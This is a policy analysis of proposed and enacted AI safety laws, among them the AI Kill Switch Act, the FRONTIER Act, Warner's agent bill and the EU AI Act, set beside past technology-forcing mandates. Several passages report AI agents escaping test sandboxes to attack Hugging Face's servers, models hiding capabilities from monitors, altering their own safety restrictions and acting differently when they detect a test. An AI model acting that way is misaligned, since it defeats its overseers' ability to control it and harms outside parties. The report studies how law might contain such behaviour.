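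Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA, would have to require companies to be able to stop inference, end users' access, suspend an account or pattern of use that poses a risk, and shut the system down. The department would only have to consider requiring other options, such as throttling, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup. A press release from the Office of Rep. Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), however, lists throttling as a required ability, and Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* does much the same.

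These capabilities largely exist for hosted models, but they may be incomplete in practice. OpenAI, for example, overlooked a running version during its July shutdown. A company that took the duty seriously would need an up-to-date list of every running copy.

None of the required capabilities deals with actions the agent has already started, such as a queued payment, and the bill doesn't require anyone to revoke the agent's credentials or undo its work. The bill also can't help with copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. It may not cover a developer that only publishes weights, although the department would have to consider how companies release their weights when it updates the definitions.

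A "covered incident" is any of the following, if it happens outside structured testing:

- The system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

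The company would have fifteen days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. Since the bill doesn't explicitly require a company to monitor its systems, a company that never looked could avoid the duty for a long time. Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest of its breaches, and the fifteen days would have started only then. Concealment is even harder to discover, because the system has hidden something from the company's monitors. Reading the chain of thought can sometimes reveal it, but this is less dependable with OpenAI's newest model.

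The definition of an unintended goal is also very broad. If hidden instructions in a client's document made the bank's agent send files to a stranger, the agent would arguably be pursuing a goal that neither the bank nor the model's developer intended. Under a literal reading of the bill, the provider would have to report every such case it learned about, which could be many for a provider with thousands of business customers. The bill would let CISA revise which companies and systems are covered, but not the definition of an incident.

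The bill probably wouldn't have covered the attack on Hugging Face that brought it attention, though Lieu's office says it addresses that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI hadn't released, while the bill excludes structured testing and covers systems offered to third parties. The test arguably ended when the agents reached another company's servers, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, and a company's lawyers would surely cite it.

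After determining that an incident had occurred, the homeland security secretary could order the company to slow, restrict or shut down the system, in proportion to the danger. The company would carry out the order itself, and Anadolu notes that the government would get no direct access to the company's servers. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then verify through audits, data or inspections. It could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while the petition was pending.

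Penalties could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. But the bill does not require companies to run routine drills showing that the switch works. Verification comes after an emergency order, so a company might not discover a forgotten copy until then.

Companies might also have to comply three months before the guidance appeared, because CISA would have 90 days to make the shutdown capability mandatory but 180 days to publish voluntary standards for how to shut a system down. This is probably tolerable for hosted models, since the developers know their own systems better than CISA does.

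The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, someone will have to reintroduce it, though Lieu will be in the leadership of a Democratic majority. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers in November but that the shape of their AI policy is still unclear.

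### The FRONTIER Act's audits

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, relies mostly on plans, reports and outside checks. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its duties grow with the developer's size:

| Developer | Threshold over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | None | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
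| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a risk framework; hire an annual compliance auditor; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment |

In its framework, a developer has to explain how it sets risk thresholds, decides whether to use a model internally, secures the model's weights and responds to incidents. The bill's list of required contents doesn't include sandboxes, traces or monitors for agents. The Commerce Department could add them when it writes minimum requirements. Otherwise, a developer could satisfy much of the list with a well-written document.

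The annual audit checks whether the developer has followed its own framework, which needs no new technology. If the developer has committed to running a monitor during every evaluation, an auditor can check the records to see whether it did. OpenAI's July evaluation would have failed such a check. But a developer that promises little can easily comply, unless Commerce sets demanding minimums.

The bill would require the verification organisation to judge whether one of the largest developers has achieved "acceptable" mitigation, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Researchers can't yet make that judgement. Suppose the benefits are worth $10 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model would pass if the chance of catastrophe were 0.5% and fail if it were 2%, but no established method can tell those two probabilities apart for a leading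 model.

To get a licence, an organisation would have to submit its benchmarks and methods, and the Commerce Department would have to find every element of the plan adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation. Officials might be unable to make that finding honestly for any applicant. A more practical approach would be to license the best methods available and treat the probability as a matter of judgement. The bill allows for improvement by requiring Commerce to revoke a licence if new technology makes the organisation's methods obsolete. The rules would be due within 180 days of enactment.

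The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a new finding. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

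This power reaches internal tests, which the Kill Switch Act may not. It would also let the government act before any harm occurs, whereas under that act the homeland security secretary would first need to determine that an incident had taken place. But the threshold is high, since a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face came nowhere near that threshold, so the government would have had to argue that the same agents could have gone on to do far worse.

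The reporting requirement is easier to trigger. The bill counts loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident and makes no exception for when it happens during a test, though it does exempt deception that a test was designed to elicit. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the July attack, provided its staff recognised what was happening.

The Kill Switch Act would directly require developers to keep a working off switch, while the FRONTIER Act only assumes they have one, since it allows orders to suspend a model. The two bills also overlap. The FRONTIER Act would make its orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both as written, companies could dispute which department had the authority to act in an emergency.

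Another weakness is that the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally capable agents with less computing power, those agents could fall outside the law, and only Congress could bring them back in.

The bill has been with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee since July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in the areas it covers: incident reporting, outside audits and transparency about catastrophic risk. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that some AI safety advocates worry this would remove the state rules before the federal ones were ready. Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a framework. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised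 version that would keep more protective state laws, but Broadband Breakfast found no accompanying bill text.

### Senator Warner's agent bill

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act comes closest to regulating agents themselves, but it mainly covers those that act for consumers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, explains that large online platforms would have to admit a customer's chosen agent on the same terms as the customer. In return, the agent's provider would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and accept duties of care and loyalty to the user.

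The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft, would require an agent to keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request. The user could revoke the agent's authority at any time. The agent could pass that authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission, and the second agent would then have the same duties. Platforms would need a way to verify whom an agent acts for and to learn immediately when the user withdraws permission.

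The draft would cover platforms with more than 50 million American customers, including personal finance services, so a very large bank would have to accept its customers' agents. It wouldn't cover the bank's own onboarding agent, which acts for the bank.

A company can keep records and issue short-lived permissions within its own systems, but making a revocation take effect everywhere is harder. If an agent has handed part of a purchase to a second agent, the user's cancellation has to reach both the second agent and the shop before the payment clears. The draft would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 180 days to find open protocols for this or, if there are none, publish model standards. Platforms would have 120 days to disclose how to connect to their interfaces, a deadline two months before NIST's.

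The duty of loyalty is the hardest to check. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, observes that the bill's technical prerequisites are not yet in place and that verifying an agent's faithfulness is very hard. Suppose an agent buys a $300 flight when there was one for $280. It may have been serving the seller or choosing a shorter layover. The record of its actions would show the purchase but probably not the reason. An independent body could certify the agent, which would create a presumption that it complied, but the certifier would have the same difficulty.

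Davis Wright Tremaine also finds that the bill doesn't settle who pays when an agent makes a purchase its user never authorised. Kolt (2025), in *Challenges in Governing AI Agents*, had similarly asked how the law would divide liability among users, developers and intermediaries. In such a dispute, a good trace could show what happened, but a court would still have to decide who bears the loss.

Warner introduced the bill on 21 July, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026) says the Secure AI Development Act, part of the same package, would establish a mandatory secure testing environment for the most advanced models before deployment. The act depends on sandboxes that such models can't escape, and sandboxing failed at OpenAI that month. Its incident reporting system would be voluntary. On 29 September,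 Ted Cruz blocked another of Warner's bills, the AI Risk Management and Security Act, by objecting to the Senate passing it by unanimous consent (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

### State laws and the White House Accord

American states have passed laws and Congress is considering bills, and both mainly require developers to publish information and report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Trahan's office describes Illinois SB 315 as a closely related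 frontier-safety statute, and her bill as introduced would override such duties in all three states.

New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than the fifteen days in the Kill Switch Act, but a company still has to notice the incident first. OpenAI took nine days to link the break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents.

Publication requirements address a gap in safety disclosure. Kolt's team examined 67 agents and found that fewer than 20% of their developers disclosed a formal safety policy and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations. Those figures are from early 2025, and disclosure may have improved since. But the state laws apply to developers of the largest models, and many companies that build agents rent a model from another company. A start-up that sells onboarding agents to banks could be exempt from all three laws.

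Two California bills from 2025 address who should check AI systems. SB 813 proposed that state-approved private organisations verify their safety. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would let people report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill specifies how an auditor should measure whether a monitor works. Enrolment could expose an auditor who takes money to approve a bad system, but not one who in good faith uses a test that the agent recognises as a test. The legislative session for these bills has closed, so any bill that did not become law would have to be reintroduced.

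President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is not a law and they face no legal penalty for breaking it. It could still be useful if the auditors publish what they find. Like the state laws, it mostly concerns how a company supervises itself, and a company could keep every promise in it and still be unable to stop a particular agent.

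### Standards and guidance

Laws that use terms like "adequate" or "effective" leave the details to standards bodies. NIST began an initiative on agent standards in early 2026, covering security, identity and the protocols that let agents work together. It has also been adapting its general catalogue of security controls to single-agent and multi-agent systems. NIST's guidance is voluntary, but it could matter more than some of the bills, because regulators and courts often treat following a recognised standard as evidence of reasonable care.

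Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would expand that role. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced it on 9 September, and it would direct NIST to write guidelines on tracking agents, verifying who built them, monitoring their actions and deciding whether those actions are acceptable, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Its sponsors had not formally introduced it by mid-September. Of all the American proposals, it comes closest to addressing the need to work out how to control agents before the law can require it.

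Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is more practical than most of the legislation. It advises companies to limit an agent's access and autonomy before deployment, name the people accountable for it, apply technical controls throughout its life, and train and inform its users. A bank could start on nearly all of this with existing tools. Because the framework is voluntary, it doesn't have to define what counts as failing, which is the hard part of the EU's requirement for "effective" oversight.

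In Britain, a legal power to order AI shutdowns is still a proposal. Like the American bills, it would be useful only if the company could find and stop every running copy of a system. It would also need someone in government who can quickly tell when a shutdown is justified.

China's newest rules in this area, in force since July 2026, govern human-like interaction services. They target companion chatbots, so they have little bearing on an agent that opens bank accounts. China's more general Cybersecurity Law is more relevant because it requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, the same minimum as the EU's AI Act. A network log can show that an agent contacted a credit bureau, but usually not why it chose one director over another.

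### Which duties have a tool behind them

In the table, "exists" means a competent company could comply using current tools, and "partial" means the tools work only in some settings or have unknown error rates. These ratings are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Measure and status in December 2026 | Duty | Tool presupposed | State of the tool | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
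| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 26; apply to credit systems from December 2027 | Record events automatically; keep logs for six months | Traces of agent runs | Exists inside one company; missing across several | National authorities; financial supervisors for banks |
| EU AI Act, Article 14; same date | Let people oversee, override and stop the system | Accurate alarms, holds on irreversible actions, a safe stop | Partial | Provider first, then the same authorities |
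| EU AI Act, Articles 26 and 72; same date | Monitor the system in use and after sale | Monitors for long runs and for interacting agents | Partial; largely missing for interacting agents | The same authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55; in force | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risk, report serious incidents | Tests that models don't recognise; incident detection | Partial | European AI Office |
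| AI Kill Switch Act; in House committee | Keep the ability to stop a model and cut off its users | Central shutdown and a list of running copies | Exists for hosted models if the list is complete; missing for downloaded copies | Homeland Security, through CISA |
| AI Kill Switch Act; in House committee | Report incidents, including concealment | A monitor that catches what a system hides | Partial at best | Homeland Security, through CISA |
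| FRONTIER Act; in House committees | Publish a framework and pass a compliance audit | Company records | Exists | Outside auditor, Commerce Department, attorneys general |
| FRONTIER Act; in House committees | Show that benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | A reliable estimate of catastrophic risk | Missing | Licensed verification organisation, Commerce Department |
| AI AGENT Act; in Senate committee | Keep records, verify agents, revoke their authority | Identifiers and revocation that work between companies | Partial | FTC and certification bodies |
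| AI AGENT Act; in Senate committee | Act loyally for the user | A test of an agent's faithfulness | Missing | FTC and certification bodies |
| Secure AI Development Act; introduced in the Senate | Test advanced models in a secure environment | A sandbox that holds against the model under test | Partial | Federal government |
| California SB 53, in force; New York RAISE Act, from January 2027; Illinois SB 315, enacted | Mainly publish safety plans and report incidents | Incident detection | Plans need no new tool; detection is partial | State authorities |
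| California SB 813 and AB 1405; introduced in 2025, session now closed | Verify AI systems; register auditors | Tests with known error rates | Partial | State of California |
| White House Accord; signed, voluntary | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | None specified | Not applicable | The companies' own auditors and boards |
| NIST's agent work and Singapore's framework; voluntary | None; they recommend controls | Permission limits, identifiers, monitoring, human approval | Mostly exists for a single agent | Nobody, unless a contract or regulator adopts them |
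| UK shutdown power; proposed | Stop a system when the government orders it | Central shutdown and a list of running copies | Exists for hosted models if the list is complete | Not settled |
| China's Cybersecurity Law; in force | Keep network logs for six months | Network logging | Exists, but shows little of an agent's reasoning | Chinese authorities |

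## Can a legal mandate bring a missing safeguard into being?

Several of the duties that legislators have written or proposed for AI depend on tools that are partial or missing. This is unusual because law normally lags behind technology, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), a proposal for regulating AI, is itself an example of that lag. Gillian Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, of Anthropic, first released it in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-2. By the time a law journal published the finished article, OpenAI had reached GPT-5.

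Waiting for better information can also make a technology harder to change. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described this dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. A bank can easily stop using an onboarding agent after a month, but after five years it may no longer have the staff who used to do the work.

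A government can avoid the wait by legislating early, but it may then demand a safeguard that nobody can supply. A technology-forcing rule deliberately requires more than existing technology can achieve, so that industry has to develop something better. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) uses a narrower definition, under which the technology must already have worked in an experiment or pilot but not yet be ready for widespread commercial use. A mandate for a safeguard that has never been shown to work would fall outside that definition.

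### Catalytic converters

In the 1950s, lawyers for Los Angeles County advised that it couldn't require pollution controls on cars until someone had perfected a device and put it on the market, which gave carmakers little reason to hurry. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay developing such devices.

Congress reversed the order in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970. Cars from the 1975 model year had to emit at least 90% less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide than the limits for 1970 models allowed, and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the limits at 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons and 3.4 for carbon monoxide, and published the test procedure at the same time. Carmakers could use any technology to meet them.

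The required emission controls were not ready when the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed the evidence in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). Carmakers and their suppliers had submitted data on 500 test vehicles, and only one met both emission limits. Nobody had driven a test car the 50,000 miles over which cars had to keep meeting those limits. The National Academy of Sciences found that the technology was not yet available, but that the larger manufacturers might still succeed in time.

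The act let the EPA suspend the 1975 limits for one year. The EPA refused, and the carmakers sued. The court didn't suspend the limits either, but sent the decision back to the agency, as ELR's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) summarises. The EPA then set interim 1975 limits of 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide per mile.

*Effect of Emissions Regulation on Vehicle Attributes, Cost, and Price* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004) describes further delays. In 1977 Congress postponed the original hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981, and about a third of petrol cars from 1981 and 1982 still received waivers. Congress also loosened the nitrogen oxide limit, and the original 0.4-gram limit didn't take effect until 1994, 18 years late.

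Yet the technology arrived on time. According to the National Research Council, no 1974 model had a catalytic converter, but more than 80% of 1975 models did. The interim limits were weaker than Congress had wanted, but the old engines still couldn't meet them. By 1981, 69% of new cars had the more advanced three-way catalyst or fuel injection. Refiners had to change their petrol too, because lead makes a catalyst less effective.

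By 1981, emission controls cost roughly $875 to $1,350 per car in 2002 dollars. Chen and colleagues found that carmakers had tended to overestimate costs and regulators to underestimate them, with the carmakers generally further off. A government that asks AI companies what a safeguard will cost should expect them to overestimate too.

### Trains that brake themselves

On 12 September 2008, a commuter train ran a red signal in Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within five weeks, the United States enacted a law requiring positive train control, a system that slows or stops a train if the driver makes certain mistakes. Railroads had to install it by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain toxic chemicals.

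The law required systems that could prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering work zones, and trains passing through switches left in the wrong position. Railroads could choose their own systems, as long as one railroad's trains could communicate with another's track.

The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* traces prototypes to 1983. Some worked but cost too much to use nationwide. A complete system has more than 20 major components. The Government Accountability Office's *Positive Train Control* (2015) reports that some of these existed before the law, but nobody had designed or tested them to work with so many others. One large freight railroad also had to work out which of 260 other railroads using its track needed the equipment.

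By 2015, 20 of the 29 railroads that GAO interviewed expected to miss the deadline by one to five years. The head of the commuter railroads' trade association said in a statement published by METRO Magazine that the deadline was never realistic. Two months before the deadline, Congress moved it to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that had installed all the hardware and acquired the radio spectrum they needed. On 29 December 2020, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was operating on all 57,536 required miles. The original mandate had covered about 70,000 miles, but the total fell, partly because the regulator exempted some lines that would no longer carry toxic chemicals.

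People probably died because of the delay. The Congressional Research Service describes two fatal Amtrak accidents after the original deadline, in Washington State in December 2017 and in South Carolina in February 2018. Both happened on track where the system was being installed but was not yet working.

The mandate produced the safeguard, but it still looks like poor value on the regulator's own figures. The regulator estimated that installation would cost about $14 billion and prevent $90 million of harm a year, so the safety benefits would take more than 150 years to cover the cost of installation. Maintenance would cost another $850 million a year. Supporters also expected business benefits, but the systems most railroads chose offered few.

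### Cars that detect drunk drivers

In the infrastructure law of November 2021, Congress directed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require impaired-driving prevention technology in new cars. The technology would have to detect impairment passively, without the driver blowing into a tube, and then prevent or limit driving. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024) gives 2024 as the deadline for a final rule, but the document itself, issued that January, was only an advance notice, an early step in which an agency asks for information.

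According to CBT News' *Controversial kill switch mandate lives on*, NHTSA missed the deadline and has no timeline for a rule, and no product on the market meets the law's standard for passive detection. In February 2026, the agency sent Congress a further report, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*. The agency considered the error rate near the legal alcohol limit unacceptably high and warned that even 99.9% accuracy could produce millions of errors.

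The cause is the same as for the bank's false alarms. If sober people started their cars 100 million times a day, a detector that was wrong once in a thousand times would block 100,000 of those starts, including some by people on their way to a hospital.

Carmakers have paid no penalty because none has broken a rule. The statute sets a deadline for the regulator, and manufacturers' obligations begin only after the regulator has acted. In January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against defunding the rule, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan* (2026), but the mandate has still not produced a safeguard.

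### Why some mandates worked

Airbags are a useful comparison with the catalyst because they involved the same companies in the same decade. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, write that in 1970 NHTSA ordered automatic crash protection for front seats by July 1973. General Motors tested airbags in 1,000 cars and then offered them to customers, but withdrew them after selling only about 10,000. Airbags returned in the late 1980s, mostly because buyers had begun to want them.

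Lee and colleagues discuss the researchers David Gerard and Lester Lave's explanation that the EPA's threats were more credible than NHTSA's. NHTSA could delay its own rule, so carmakers had good reason to lobby it. The EPA could grant a delay of only one year, and anything longer needed an act of Congress. Lee and colleagues add that the difficulty of the technology also mattered, especially where carmakers had to develop it with suppliers.

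They also counted 2,108 patents for emission controls and 6,357 for car safety between 1968 and 1998, and found that safety patents increased with the cost of complying with safety rules. Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, but this suggests that a mandate can encourage research even when the resulting product takes many years to reach customers. A law meant to produce a better monitor could likewise fail, leading to many papers and prototypes that no bank uses.

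Credibility also depends on testing. Under the system the National Research Council describes, carmakers must submit data each year on each engine family before they can sell it. Regulators and manufacturers later test cars already in use, and regulators can order a recall. The railroad regulator began in a much weaker position. GAO found that the regulator couldn't tell from the railroads' annual reports how much progress each railroad had made or what was delaying it.

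The histories suggest that a mandate needs a measurable target, a plausible technical route, a penalty that companies believe will be enforced, and a regulator that can test the result. Four examples are too few to prove this, and positive train control succeeded without fully meeting any of these conditions, though it took five extra years.

| Condition | Catalytic converters | Positive train control | Drunk-driver detection | Containing AI agents |
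|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable target | Grams per mile | Four kinds of accident to prevent | Not written yet | None overall; possible for some parts |
| Plausible technical route | One test car met the limits by 1972 | Prototypes, but untested across railroads | Not yet accurate enough | Good for stopping hosted models; poor for verifying an AI overseer |
| Credible penalty | Up to $10,000 a car, but deadlines moved | Small fines; later extensions required progress | None until a rule exists | Mostly proposed and untested |
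| Regulator able to test | Yes | Partly | No agreed test | Only in part |
| Result | Catalysts on time; full limits years late | In full operation five years late | No rule | Not yet known |

### No "grams per mile" for containment

Emissions per mile can be compared across cars because a mile is always the same distance and the exhaust gas itself does the harm. The nearest equivalent for agents would be escapes per million runs. But a run might be ten steps of filling in a form or two days of hacking, and an escape might be a visit to an unapproved website or an attack on a company. The rates from AISI's and Anthropic's 2026 evaluations differ by a factor of about 2,000, largely because they were testing and counting different things. A legal limit on escapes would mean very little until somebody standardised both the task and the definition of an escape.

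Serious failures are also rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 100,000 ends in an escape, a tester needs about 300,000 runs without an escape. At eight hours each, that is 2.4 million hours of agent time. The result would apply to one model in one harness, and the developer might replace the model within months. Carmakers also had to certify each family of engines every year, but new AI models, unlike the engines of 1975, may be better at defeating their safeguards than the models they replace.

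A good measurement can fail if the product can detect the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers helped to uncover this by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Some leading AI models also behave differently when they detect a test, though nobody programmed them to. For an agent, the equivalent of a road test would be real use, where an escape can harm other people.

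Some parts of containment are easier to measure. An official could order a developer to halt every running copy of a model and time how long it took. OpenAI took nine days in July 2026 to shut down the last version of the model family behind the Hugging Face attack, so a one-hour limit would have required it to act much faster, using methods that engineers already understand. A tester could also try 1,000 forbidden connections from inside a sandbox and count how many succeeded.

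A company could pass both tests and still run an agent that sends passport numbers through an approved mail service. Laws could require the measurable parts now, but legislators would be wrong to call the result safe containment. Verifying an AI overseer has no equivalent of the one car that passed in 1972, and a deadline wouldn't produce one.

### The EU's late standards

The EU planned to have technical standards ready before the AI Act's duties began. The Act sets out what a high-risk system must achieve, such as effective human oversight, and leaves the details to harmonised standards. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the part of the law that standard covers.

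In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on topics including logging, human oversight and cybersecurity by April 2025. They missed the deadline, but the duties for systems the Act lists by use, including credit scoring, were still due to start on 2 August 2026. A bank could legally have complied without the standards, but it would have had to decide for itself what "effectively" meant, without knowing whether its supervisor would agree.

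In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would have tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support, with final dates in case these were not ready. The adopted law sets fixed dates instead. Systems listed by use now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The change took effect in late July 2026, less than a week before the original deadline.

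Fixed dates make planning easier for companies and remove the incentive to slow down the committees writing the standards, but they don't ensure that the standards will be ready. If the standards are late again, companies will ask for another postponement and can point to this one as a precedent.

The standards were late partly because tools were missing and partly because committees take a long time to agree. Basic logging inside one bank is already possible, but measuring whether a reviewer can catch an agent's mistake in time is still a research problem. The postponement delayed both requirements, so banks gained 16 more months before they had to do even basic logging.

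The delay may also have a lasting effect, because the Act mostly exempts systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that installs its agent in early 2027 may therefore avoid duties that would have applied under the original timetable. But agents change often, and lawyers will presumably argue about which updates count as significant.

### When a fine pays for research

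Suppose a law required AI developers to have a monitor that nobody has built yet, and set the same fines as the AI Kill Switch Act, which would allow up to $2 million a day for most violations. A company that was sure it would be fined the maximum every day would expect to pay $730 million over a year. If a $500 million research programme could produce the monitor in time to avoid those fines, it would pay for itself within that year.

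If the company thinks there is only a 10% chance of enforcement, the expected fine falls to $73 million. The research would then take nearly seven years to pay for itself, so a company interested only in money would skip it and risk the fine. The programme would pay for itself within a year only if the chance of enforcement were above about 68%.

Research can also fail. Even if enforcement is certain, the programme saves an expected $365 million in the first year, less than it costs, if it has only a 50% chance of producing a working monitor. A harsh penalty therefore works best when a plausible technical route already exists.

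The expected fine would probably be lower still. The U.S. House bill sets $2 million as a maximum and directs officials to consider good-faith efforts. It also excuses minor violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. These provisions are sensible for honest mistakes, but a company that doubts it can build the monitor might spend just enough to look as if it is trying. Chrysler was suspected of this in the 1970s, when it spent only 10% to 16% as much on emissions research as General Motors and Ford did.

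Enforcement is also less likely when every company misses the deadline. If one carmaker had failed in 1975, the EPA could have stopped it from selling cars, and customers would have bought from its rivals. If all of them had failed, the agency would have had to close an industry that supported about one American job in seven. The D.C. Circuit wrote that the power to do so "would undoubtedly never be exercised". Similarly, no government is likely to shut down every major AI provider at once when banks and hospitals depend on them. Collingridge's dilemma thus makes penalties harder to enforce as well as making changes expensive.

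Each company's best choice then depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Suppose the chance of a fine is 90% if a rival has complied but 10% if nobody has. The expected fine over a year is $657 million in the first case and $73 million in the second. A company should spend $500 million on research if it thinks another will succeed, and wait if it thinks everyone else is waiting. It is therefore stable for all of them to invest or for all of them to wait, and companies that talk to each other will probably settle on waiting because it is cheaper.

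The court also worried about the company that goes first. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors on emissions, but catalysts made cars more expensive and less pleasant to drive. If the EPA relaxed the limits late to help slower companies, Ford would have paid for equipment it didn't need and that made its cars harder to sell. A developer that slowed its agents to monitor them properly would be in the same position if the government then postponed the rule. The EU's postponement had this effect on any company that had prepared for August 2026.

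Outside suppliers have a stronger reason to go first. Catalyst makers such as Engelhard could sell to the whole car industry once carmakers had to comply. A start-up that built a reliable monitor could likewise sell it to every developer, provided its investors believed the deadline would hold.

### Prescribed tools, targets and private regulators

The simplest mandate requires developers to use a specific tool. For example, a rule requiring them to block outside connections by default during tests would be easy to write and check, and would have prevented most of the breaches of 2026 if developers had followed it. This kind of mandate suits tools that already work but go unused. It does little for research, because a company that installs the required tool gains nothing from inventing a better one. Lee and colleagues note that even a rule requiring the best available technology gives companies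 little incentive to improve it.

A performance target sets the result and leaves the method open, as the grams-per-mile limits did. Engineers can then look for the cheapest solution, including one that legislators had never heard of. At least in the United States, governments can lawfully set a target that current technology can't meet, since the Supreme Court upheld such technology-forcing standards in 1976 (Equitable Growth, 2016). For AI agents, performance targets can cover only the parts of containment that people can measure.

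Legislators often add a feasibility clause, which grants more time if the technology isn't ready. The Clean Air Act's strict clause allowed a suspension only if it was essential to the public interest or public health. The carmaker also had to show that the technology was unavailable and that it had made all good-faith efforts, and the National Academy of Sciences' findings could not contradict its case. The later train extensions also depended on progress. GAO (2013) had earlier supported letting the regulator grant extensions case by case, so that it could give more time to a railroad with a real problem without excusing all the others.

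The clause in the drunk-driving mandate is much weaker. It lets NHTSA extend its own deadline if a standard can't meet the usual legal requirements for vehicle safety rules, which include being practicable. Protecting drivers from a detector that doesn't work is reasonable, but carmakers have no deadline until NHTSA issues the standard. An AI law with a similar clause could leave developers without a deadline while the regulator waits for research.

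An EPA official had argued for refusing the suspension because it is easier to relax an overly strict rule later than to tighten a weak one that companies have relied on. The court's worry about Ford is a good objection to this argument. A clause that gave extra time only to the companies that needed it, and charged them for each extra month, would preserve some of the leader's advantage.

Hadfield and Clark propose regulatory markets, in which the government would set the required outcomes and license private regulators, and companies would have to buy regulatory services from one of them. In their example, a private regulator uses machine learning to sample a bank's transactions automatically and audit its AI systems. The government would check whether each private regulator was achieving the required outcomes, and could set rules to keep competition fair.

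The proposal for regulatory markets responds to two problems. Legislatures struggle to turn broad aims into technical requirements. When they delegate that work to industry standards bodies, private experts make choices that voters' representatives should make. The EU's standards raise the second problem, because how many mistaken rejections a bank's reviewers may miss is partly a question of fairness. Under regulatory markets, elected governments would set that limit, and private regulators would compete to find the best way to meet it. The fees these regulators charge would also help pay for developing better ways to test monitors, which otherwise attracts little private money.

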